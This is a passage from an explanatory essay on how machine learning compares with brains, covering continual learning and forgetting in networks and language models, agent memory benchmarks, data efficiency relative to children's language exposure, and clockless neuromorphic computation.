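u ← ρu + (1 − ρ)|h| Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's activity, w_out are its outgoing weights, and ρ sets how slowly the average changes. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. At each step the method replaces a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units. A new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network before it has learned something. It is also protected from replacement at first.

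Networks trained with continual backpropagation, which replaces some units during training, kept learning new tasks well. An ordinary penalty on large weights also helped, without replacing any units. Continual backpropagation and two related methods later performed poorly in a harder test, a constantly changing video game that never restarts.

Neuroscientists think renewal in brains has a similar purpose. Spines appear and disappear throughout life, and rodents keep producing new neurons in the hippocampus, though experts disagree about whether adult humans do. But in 2014 Katherine Akers and colleagues found that mice forgot more when the researchers increased production of new neurons after learning. Continual backpropagation isn't designed to preserve what a network learned on old tasks either, so an engineer who wants stable learning would have to combine it with a method that is.

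### Teaching a language model something new

Researchers have also studied these problems in language models, where the usual way to add a skill is *supervised fine-tuning*, further training on examples of correct answers. Larger models don't necessarily forget less. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting worsened as models grew from one to seven billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. When supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved the new skill equally, reinforcement learning preserved old skills better. What best predicted forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had drifted from its original ones, measured by the KL divergence:

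KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability the original model gives to answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training.

A toy experiment explains the connection. A network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by answering with any digit of the same kind. A network rewarded for any even answer can keep answering 4 when shown a 4, while one trained on arbitrary labels may have to learn to answer 0, which changes it more than the task requires. Drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models. When the team chose labels that required the least possible drift, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore comes from staying close to the original model, and engineers can get it in other ways.

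One of these is self-distillation, in which a model teaches itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a model. The first saw a worked example along with each question. The second saw only the question, wrote an answer, and was trained to match the probabilities the first copy gave to each word of that answer. On a tool-use test, the model solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% with examples, so the copy with examples could teach the other. One model learned three skills in sequence this way and kept them all, whereas with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined once training on the next began. The method moves what a model can do with help from its context into its weights, loosely as the hippocampus is thought to pass on what it has learned to the neocortex.

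Self-distillation doesn't always work so well. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using a related method in which the teacher sees feedback. The best version raised the mathematics score from 33% to 56%, but by the end of the sequence it was back to 34%, and tool use had fallen from 49% to 10%. Another version, whose teacher changed quickly, collapsed. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

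The strongest recent result uses something no brain can do. In *grafting*, from Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, engineers go back to an earlier saved version of the model, called the donor, and train that on the new material. They then add a fraction of the resulting change to the finished model:

w_new = w_finished + λ(w_donor after training − w_donor before)

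If training moves a donor weight from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the same weight in the finished model goes from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.1. When the new material is very different from the old, the method also blocks changes to the most sensitive weights, which it identifies using Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does.

A small model was taught 1,125 facts about an invented world. With grafting, it learned nearly all of them and its mathematics scores did not fall. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the facts equally well but lowered those scores, while self-distillation preserved the scores but taught it fewer facts. In the best version, blocking one change in a thousand was enough. Each of these experiments added one body of material to a model of at most eight billion parameters, so they don't show what would happen after a hundred grafts.

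They also suggest that language models lose plasticity. In OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, each stage of training after the first made the model harder to improve, and the best donors came from before its initial training ended.

Other methods add separate storage to the network. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes models with a large bank of memory slots. Each input uses only a few slots, and training changes only the slots most relevant to the new facts. This gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than changing all the weights or training a small add-on to them. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) found similar benefits after adding memory slots to existing models.

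### Learning without changing the weights

Most AI agents in use today learn more simply, by keeping records of their work while their weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well this works on 301 problems in six sequences: 19 software repairs, 90 scans of radio signals, 20 medical studies, 40 questions about a database, 120 problems in a poker task and 12 sales forecasts. Each sequence has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only from experience.

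In the database sequence, for example, an agent answers questions about product reviews and earns more for using fewer queries. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that learns these details early can answer later questions quickly. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

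A high score could simply mean that a model was good at databases to begin with. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its experience and once with a fresh start for every problem, and measured the *gain*:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.4 without experience and 0.6 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.2/0.6, or 33%. The benchmark also reports reward, which compares each system with GPT-5.4 starting fresh.

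The table shows results for two models. "Full context" means the model is given the whole history. With a notepad, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a list of lessons. Claude Code is a programming agent that shortens its history when it gets too long.

| System | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost of a run |
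|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 |

Keeping everything in the context earned more reward than using dedicated memory systems. Its advantage on gain is less certain, because Mem0 matched full context with GPT-5.4. The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page puts Mem0 ahead, with a gain of 22.4% compared with 18.9% for full context. Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Agents often repeated early mistakes despite feedback, and none learned much from the medical studies.

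Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first problem after conditions change, which depends on old knowledge, from the gain on later problems, which depends on new learning. GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no gain on those first problems. It adapted to each set of conditions but carried little over to the next. The benchmark included no systems that change their weights, so it can't show whether grafting or self-distillation would do better.

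Whether memory seems useful also depends on how much the tasks have in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues designed task sequences so that parts of earlier solutions could be reused, and compared them with sequences without that guarantee. The sequences designed for reuse revealed clear differences between memory designs. In the others, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm.

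### Newer models and longer histories

In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the 12 original systems, although the same site ranked GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other tests. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested somewhat newer models. Five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, built machine-learning models for a series of related problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. The team compared agents that kept their files and history with agents that started afresh.

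Efficiency here is the average of the best score so far, taken over the whole time limit. With a 30-minute limit, an agent that reaches 0.8 after five minutes and never improves gets 0.8 × 25/30 = 0.67. If it takes 15 minutes to reach the same score, it gets 0.40. Experience improved efficiency for all five agents, by 3 to 21 points on a 100-point scale. It raised the final score substantially only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 7.6 points. For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the final score fell by just under one point. Agents with experience mostly produced a first working solution sooner, and agents without it caught up later. More capable models may have less to gain from remembering.

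Opus 5 also had the best result in the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which gives agents 120 professional jobs, each with five stages that must be passed in order. It passed 47.7% of the stages. Passing a stage requires both skill at the work and learning from it, so this figure does not measure learning alone.

Keeping everything in the context is a good method only while the history is fairly short. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents solve up to 40 ordinary programming tasks in one session. With a context of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and summaries of anything older, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as when they started each task afresh. With room for a million tokens of raw history, they did worse than with fresh starts, Opus 4.6 by 7.1 points and GPT-5.4 by 4.3, and DeepSeek v4 Pro did 15.1 points worse.

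### Which mechanisms a machine needs

The brain's capacity for stable online learning is worth copying, because an assistant that learned its user's work over years without losing its other skills would be useful. It is harder to justify copying the brain's mechanisms, because a machine, unlike an animal, can store its data exactly, retrain from the beginning, and copy itself.

Retraining on all the data avoids both forgetting and loss of plasticity, but the cost mounts up. If a new batch of data arrives each month and the machine retrains on everything so far, then after n months it has processed

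1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

batches. For 100 months that is 5,050 batches, compared with 100 if it trains only on what is new, or 105 if it adds 5% of old data each time. Replay is therefore useful to a machine because it saves computing power. Nothing in this argument requires a hippocampus or a period of sleep.

Protecting important weights is most useful when the old data are gone, perhaps because a customer asked for them to be deleted or a small robot has no room to store them. Grafting's use of the Fisher information suggests that it can also help as a supplement. Renewing units matters for a single network that has to keep learning indefinitely. A developer who can return to an earlier saved version has another way to recover plasticity, and nobody has shown that renewing units would improve a large language model.

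Learning is less risky for an artificial system because it can be copied. A company can train a copy, test it on old tasks, and discard it if it has forgotten them. It could also keep a separate copy for every skill, but a copy that learned only Portuguese would gain nothing from what another learned about Italian. When thousands of copies learn from different users, combining what they learned is also a problem that brains don't have.

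Of the brain's mechanisms, separate fast and slow memory stores are the most likely to be a good solution. Language models already learn quickly in context and slowly in their weights, and self-distillation is one way to connect the two. But even a machine that stores memories exactly needs a way to judge which ones still apply. In one of Froger's sessions, an agent wrote a script that stopped after reading 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that lessons from one kind of programming task could harm work on another. Retrieving only lessons from the same kind of task raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816.

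In 2017 Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued that forgetting helps animals for a similar reason, by clearing out details that are no longer true or never mattered. A machine could get the same benefit by marking a memory as out of date while keeping it in storage. It may also be able to learn when to trust its memories. Froger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on sequences of office-style tasks, with history carried over from each task to the next. On programming tasks it had never practised, a long session lowered its score by 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 for a model trained on the same kind of tasks one at a time. The model trained on sequences also tested its code more than twice as often.

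## Learning from little data

A network that keeps its old skills still needs data to learn each new one, and language models appear to need far more than children do. *Sample efficiency* is how much performance a learner gets from a given amount of data. To compare two learners, let n(p) be the smallest amount of data with which a learner reaches performance p. Then

efficiency of A relative to B = n_B(p) / n_A(p)

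If Ana can pass a Portuguese exam after 200 hours of lessons and Ben needs 600, Ana is three times as efficient. The comparison is fair only if both take the same exam and we know what each knew beforehand, because Ana might already speak Spanish. We also have to count only the hours each needed to pass, leaving out any lessons Ben took after he could have passed.

### What children hear and models read

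Children hear roughly 100,000 to a million words a month, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). The paper puts the upper limit by age three at 30 to 40 million. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects three estimates for age five, ranging from 6 to 60 million. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives about 100 million by age 13 (range 50 to 200 million), and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million by college age.

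Developers train language models on trillions of words. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, while the companies behind the strongest models don't publish their figures. At 1.3 tokens to a word, 36 trillion tokens come to about 28 trillion words. Compared with a 13-year-old, that is

28 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 280,000

times as many. But much of this text may resemble Ben's extra lessons, and grammar offers a way to check. A standard test called BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. People score about 90%.

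*Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, scored 74% after training on about 300 billion tokens. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, report 75% for a GPT-2 model of similar size and design trained on about 2,300 times fewer words. GPT-BERT, which also learns by filling in missing words, scored 86% with 100 million words and 81% with 10 million.

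These small models have one advantage over a child, since they usually train on the same text several times. The first two competitions for such models did not limit this repetition, and in 2024 the organisers argued that people can keep learning from what they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this claim, and that a child hears each sentence only once.

Other abilities need more text. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard. With more text, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and world knowledge they improved more slowly than models trained on artificial text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the circuits behind in-context learning form only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than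 anyone hears in a childhood.

### What the ratio leaves out

A child also sees. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina can send the brain about 10 million bits a second. By about the age of four, a child has been awake for some 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Two eyes could have sent

2 × 10⁷ × 5.8 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 144 trillion bytes. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to the same amount.

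This calculation understates the gap. Most visual input is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk at nearly the same age as sighted ones, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words. Sight probably does help them connect words to things. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's head-mounted camera. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

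Children also learn from people who respond to them, as *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* points out, while a language model learns from fixed text.

Language models learn a wider range of material than any child does. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and dialects, along with programming, mathematics and medicine. A model that only had to speak English like a ten-year-old would need much less text.

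A total also doesn't show how efficiency changes over time. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* compared how children's and models' vocabularies grow as they encounter more words. Children used their input more efficiently as they grew, but models did not, even when trained on speech addressed to children. What children learn early may help them learn later words, in which case the gap comes partly from something that develops during childhood.

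### Whether evolution did the pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A common explanation for why brains need less data than language models is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for the brain over hundreds of millions of years.

The numbers rule out a literal version of this. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of DNA letters. Each pair can take four forms, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Storing a single bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take

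10¹⁴ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 17,000

genomes. Merely naming which of 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to would take another 36 bits. Pretraining sets every weight in a network separately, and genes can't do that for a brain.

But a short rule can set many weights at once. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a *genomic bottleneck*. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* argues that animals inherit compressed instructions for circuits that perform complex tasks by instinct, and that similar compression could help artificial networks learn from less data.

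Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this in 2024. They gave each unit in a network a label and trained a much smaller network, g, to work out each weight from the labels at its two ends:

wᵢⱼ = g(labelᵢ, labelⱼ)

For example, connecting each of 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others takes a million weights. If each label has ten binary digits and g has 20 hidden units, g needs only 441 numbers to produce all the weights. The team found that, before any further training, networks compressed by several orders of magnitude could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. On complex problems, the compression also made new tasks easier to learn.

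Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex and cerebellum, produces nothing useful until it has learned. In his account, evolution supplied the learning algorithm, the architecture, the reward signals, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age. He attributes useful behaviour at birth to the brainstem and hypothalamus. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and another that makes the mouse run away.

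Patterned activity before or soon after birth is a harder case. Before a mouse's eyes open, around two weeks after birth, waves of activity sweep across the retina and into the visual system. Some neuroscientists see this as pretraining on artificial data. Mice with disrupted waves later have trouble following moving stripes, so the waves seem to matter. Byrnes accepts that they may help, but points out that they carry far less information than an adult brain contains, and guesses that they save a few days of development.

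Engineers have tried something similar with language models. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial data before training them on ordinary text. The artificial data included strings of correctly nested brackets and grids of cells that change by a hidden rule. An earlier team had reported a clear benefit from the grids. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% improvement, but it disappeared when they changed the random starting values of the part of the network that represents tokens. The change improved both models, but it helped the model trained only on ordinary text more than the one trained on grids first.

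With the same total computing power, training on the artificial data never did better than more training on ordinary text. When the artificial stage was added as an extra, it improved models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but not those with a billion. An animal also gets its inherited knowledge as an extra, because evolution takes up none of its own learning time. Such knowledge could therefore matter to a learner with only a childhood's worth of data and still be nearly useless to a company with trillions of tokens.

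### Innate structure

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known argument that children need built-in knowledge. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child who simply moved the first "is" would say, "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules work for short sentences, and children rarely hear the long ones that would show which rule is right. Chomsky concluded that children must be born with a preference for rules based on the structure of a sentence.

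Small language models have no such preference built in. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 100 million words did little better than chance at forming questions like these, and increasing the training text from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. Several models also followed rules based on word order rather than structure.

This doesn't prove that children have an innate grammar, because a different general-purpose learner might succeed, and text may lack clues that children get from the situation. Bazin and colleagues conclude only that current models haven't refuted Chomsky. Built-in grammar matters less to engineers, since models trained on much more text form such questions correctly without it. As with convolution, built-in structure helps most when data are scarce.

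### Innate rewards

Evolution could also reduce the amount of data a brain needs by determining what the brain tries to learn. In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains Byrnes's division of the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, and a *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem changes little during life and supplies rewards and other signals that train the rest of the brain.

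An animal can't learn from survival and reproduction directly, because that feedback comes too late. It needs rewards for smaller steps, such as finding food, playing and exploring. Suppose a task takes ten actions, with two options for each. A learner that guesses and gets a reward only when all ten are right needs on average 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts at the whole sequence. If it gets a reward for each correct action, it needs about two guesses per action, or 20 in total.

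Simple signals can also lead to complex knowledge. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a computer model that could detect from the start when one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is often a hand, so the model could learn to recognise hands without labels. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, it could then learn to judge where someone is looking.

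Fixed instincts must somehow respond to things they did not evolve to handle, such as jokes. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs when it senses slight danger but is basically safe, as when somebody tickles it. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter, and years later a pun can cause laughter by evoking similar patterns.

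Some evidence supports parts of this theory. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the song it is copying. These signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 types of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of their learning centre. In mice, a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we might expect if those regions hold many specific instructions. But those regions also control things like breathing and body temperature, which might need varied cells too. Marblestone acknowledges that nobody has worked out the details of Thought Assessors.

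Even if Byrnes is right, missing rewards can't explain why language models need so much text, because a model in pretraining gets feedback on every token. Added rewards could help a robot that learns by trial and error more. Engineers already design intermediate rewards for such robots, so the general idea is a good solution. But the rewards that suit a human child or a squirrel would rarely suit a robot.

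### Choosing what to learn from

Children choose much of their own data. In 2012 Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that infants were more likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising than from those in between.

A learner that chooses its own questions can need far less data than one that is given random ones. Suppose you have to find a secret number from 1 to 1,000 by asking whether it is above some other number. If you always ask about the middle of the remaining range, ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the questions are random, you will usually need more than a thousand, because you have to wait for the two that separate the number from its neighbours.

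Text is less convenient, because a learner can't easily tell which sentence would teach it most. Many researchers have tried a *curriculum*, which presents simple sentences first. According to Bazin and colleagues, ordering text by measures such as sentence length hasn't consistently helped, while orders based on how the model is learning have had substantial effects. A related method concentrates training on the words that are hardest for the model to predict. In 2025, it won the language-task award for models trained on ten million words.

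Charpentier and colleagues also let small models learn by interacting with larger ones. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and the larger one graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. This worked, but models trained in the usual way on ordinary text generally did better. Choosing data is probably a good solution where a learner can run experiments, but it is still unproven for learning language.

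### Limited working memory

Young children can hold only a few words in mind, yet they master languages better than most people who start as adults. In 1990 Elissa Newport suggested that this limitation helps, because a child who notices only small pieces of a sentence has fewer possible patterns to consider and can learn what the pieces mean before combining them.

Jeffrey Elman appeared to confirm this in 1993. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, some with clauses inside other clauses. The network failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when Elman erased it every three or four words at first and then gradually less often. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks learned such grammars as well or better without any memory limit.

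Masato Mita and colleagues revived the idea in 2025 by giving a small GPT-2 model a memory that grew during training. The model learned grammar from child-directed speech better than models whose memory was always short or always long. GPT-BERT also trains on passages of 128 tokens at first and 512 at the end, though its designers didn't test whether this helps for the reason Newport gave.

It is still unclear whether limited memory is useful to copy. Brains may have it only because holding information in active neurons uses energy, and children's learning advantage over adults could have causes other than limited memory. If limited memory does help a machine learn, engineers can impose it early in training and then remove it.

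### Getting more from the same text

Engineers have meanwhile found ways for models to learn more from the same text without studying children. Until recently they had little reason to try, because they could usually find new text instead. But the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while text on the web grows by about 3% (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-training under infinite compute*).

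Kim and colleagues asked what a developer should do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power. Going over the text repeatedly helps at first, but then the model starts to memorise it and gets worse on new text. Larger models have the same problem. The usual protection is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

Developers usually set λ to about 0.1. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times as high. With a step size η of 0.001 and λ = 3.2, each weight shrinks by 0.32% per step instead of 0.01%. Larger models then became steadily better, following the formula

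L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The loss L is the average of −log(probability) for the correct next token, so lower is better. A model with 0.3 billion parameters gets about 3.60 and one with 1.4 billion gets 3.47, but no size gets below 3.43.

The team did better with an *ensemble*, training several models from different random starts and averaging their predictions. Each model tends to pick up different useful patterns, and their mistakes partly cancel out. With enough models of 0.3 billion parameters, the loss approached 3.27. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the estimated limit of the loss as both the number and size of the models grow.

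That figure is a calculated limit for infinitely many infinitely large models, so nobody has trained the system it describes. But practical systems achieved much of the benefit. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got a smaller gain by training models to predict the next token both from normal text and from text with random tokens hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much data. They also found that ordinary language models and models that fill in hidden words throughout a passage performed about equally once both had strong weight decay. The second kind had seemed much better when text was scarce, another result of comparing against a weak baseline.

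The *slowrun* benchmark is a contest in learning from little data. Entrants get the same 100 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a child hears in ten years, and almost unlimited computing power. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) saved many versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model during training, trained each version partly to imitate the one before, and learned how much weight to give each in a combined prediction. After 960 passes over the text, the combined prediction was as good as the benchmark's reference method would achieve with 12.9 times as much data. An ordinary ensemble had already reached a factor of about 10.

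All this takes a lot of computing. The q0 models processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, to match what the reference method would learn from about 1.3 billion new ones. A change in architecture can reduce the data needed with less extra computing. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) describes a model that reuses its layers several times for each token. It needed 233 billion tokens to match an ordinary model of similar size trained on 400 billion. Each token took about twice as much computing, so the total rose by only 17%. These gains can't be multiplied together, because they were measured from different starting points.

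### The BabyLM competition

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round, noted that large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more words than children and still do worse on many tests. Entrants now get either 10 or 100 million words and may go over them about ten times.

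In 2025 the most popular approach was a curriculum, but the best entries mostly changed the model's architecture or what it learned to predict. No entry in the 100-million-word category beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, and the only new model trained on both pictures and text did worse than the organisers' own. More computing power didn't reliably improve results in the main categories.

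Qiushi Engine, an AI system for autonomous research, led the public ranking of language models trained on ten million words in September 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe how it hid more of the words near the one to be predicted, so that the model had to use information from earlier in the text. For example, if a passage mentions that somebody moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model that relies on nearby words may still guess that the key is in the "drawer". This method raised the overall score only from 42.02 to 42.25, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The leading models scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 37.5%. Training on ten million words of text still seems to teach a model almost nothing about how objects behave.

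### Learning games quickly

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because people and machines can use the same screen and controls. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network played each Atari game for about 38 days of game time, while the human tester practised for about two hours. In 2021 EfficientZero, built by Weirui Ye and colleagues, learned to predict how a game would respond and used those predictions to plan. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was 109% of the human level. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached about human level with the same amount of play and no planning. They used a larger network, learned more often from each stored experience, and regularly reset part of the network so that it could keep learning.

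This 500-fold reduction in playing time came mostly from better training methods. It doesn't make the machines equal to people at learning in general, because people start with different knowledge. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and enemies. Players took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered one. Much of a person's speed at a new game therefore comes from earlier experience or from evolution, which a network that starts from random weights lacks.

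### A missing mechanism or cheap data

The ratio of 280,000 is weak evidence that the brain has a learning mechanism machines lack. Much of the ratio is due to the breadth of what models learn and to developers having had no reason to stop adding text. When researchers limited the text and tuned the training for that smaller amount, they improved data efficiency about tenfold with standard tools. Models trained on as many words as a child hears perform nearly as well as adults on common points of grammar.

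Small models still fail at the long questions that children master by about five. Unlike children, they also don't learn new words faster as they go, and they can't learn much from context. Children probably don't learn by going over the same language hundreds of times, as these models do with text. The brain does replay some memories during sleep, but it also gets more from hearing something once than a model gets from a single pass through the text.

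Networks may learn less than children because they lack some mechanism, or because transcripts leave out much of a child's experience. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by recording most of what a few children see, hear and do, then training networks on each child's record with as much computing power as they can use. If the networks still learned much less than the child, researchers could separately test the effects of adding an inherited starting point, innate rewards or control over which events to study. The main obstacle is making the recordings, since Vong's 61 hours covered only about 1% of one child's waking life over a year and a half.

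## Working without a common clock

Neurons in the brain share no clock, so each one fires whenever its own inputs are strong enough. Artificial networks usually compute one layer at a time, and no unit produces an output until the whole previous layer has finished. Many engineers hope that machines without this wait would be faster and use less energy.

### Spikes, events and asynchrony

People often credit this advantage to "spiking networks", but the term covers several features. Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sustainable AI* that spiking units respond to events, send all-or-nothing signals and have an internal state that changes over time.

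Spikes are a kind of signal, distinct from event-driven computation and asynchrony, which are ways of computing. *Event-driven* computation means that a unit does work only when an input arrives. *Asynchrony* means that each unit updates without a common clock and without waiting for a whole layer.

A machine can have one of these without the others. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most AI models, can simulate spikes in fixed time steps, recalculating every neuron at each step even if nothing has happened. Intel's Loihi 2 is *neuromorphic hardware*, a chip for running networks of spiking, event-driven units. But its events can carry a number instead of being all or nothing, and its cores wait for one another after every time step.

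Event-driven computation is possible because a neuron's voltage decays at a known rate between inputs. A computer can wait until the next input arrives and then calculate how far the voltage has fallen. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds, for example, a voltage of 0.8 falls to about 0.29 in 100 milliseconds, and an input of 0.5 then raises it to about 0.79.

Event-driven updating saves more computation when events are rarer. Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, note that neurons in the human cortex most commonly fire about three times a second. Simulators often divide time into steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a typical synapse goes about 3,000 steps between spikes. But a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives 30,000 spikes a second, or one every 0.03 milliseconds. Skipping quiet periods therefore saves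 a lot of computation at synapses but almost none in neurons.

One team took a local learning rule that approximates backpropagation and changed it to update each synapse only when a spike reached it, while still updating the neurons on a clock. The network learned about as well as a fully clocked version, and the method scaled to two million neurons. Engineers can therefore benefit from sparse activity without giving up the clock.

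### Why order matters

Removing the clock altogether can change a network's output. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives inputs of +0.6, +0.6 and −0.5. If it adds all three before responding, the total is 0.7 and it does not fire. If it processes each input on arrival and the two positive ones come first, its voltage reaches 1.2 and it fires. If the negative input comes first or second, the voltage never rises above 0.7, so it does not fire.

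Such errors can spread. *Latency and accuracy tradeoffs in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) builds a small network in which every neuron in one layer sends the right number of spikes, however long the layer waits before firing. The wait still changes the next layer's output, because positive and negative inputs cancel only if they arrive in the same time slot. *Learning Without Clocks* (2026) addresses a related problem, where the answer depends on how a program divides a stream of events into time steps. Exact event-driven computation removes that dependence.

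Most neuromorphic chips avoid these problems by synchronising. Some make their cores wait for one another at a barrier, and others use a timer. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Loihi 2 with machines from the company SpiNNcloud, whose cores communicate asynchronously. But cores can exchange messages at any time while a timer still controls when their neurons update, so a chip labelled "asynchronous" may be asynchronous only in how its cores communicate.

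Waiting has a cost, because each step lasts as long as its slowest part plus the barrier:

t_step = t_slowest + t_barrier

Oh and Lee (2026), in *SpikeBill*, simulated a large spiking image network spread over 506 Loihi 2 chips. The busiest core needed 20 microseconds per step, but the busiest link between cores needed 94, so even the busiest core spent most of the step waiting.

The barrier also takes more signals as a machine grows. In the chip design in *AIGOR* (2026), every core sends a signal to every other core at each step, so 100 cores send 100 × 99 = 9,900 signals. If each core signalled only four neighbours, 400 would be enough.

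### Networks trained to run without waiting

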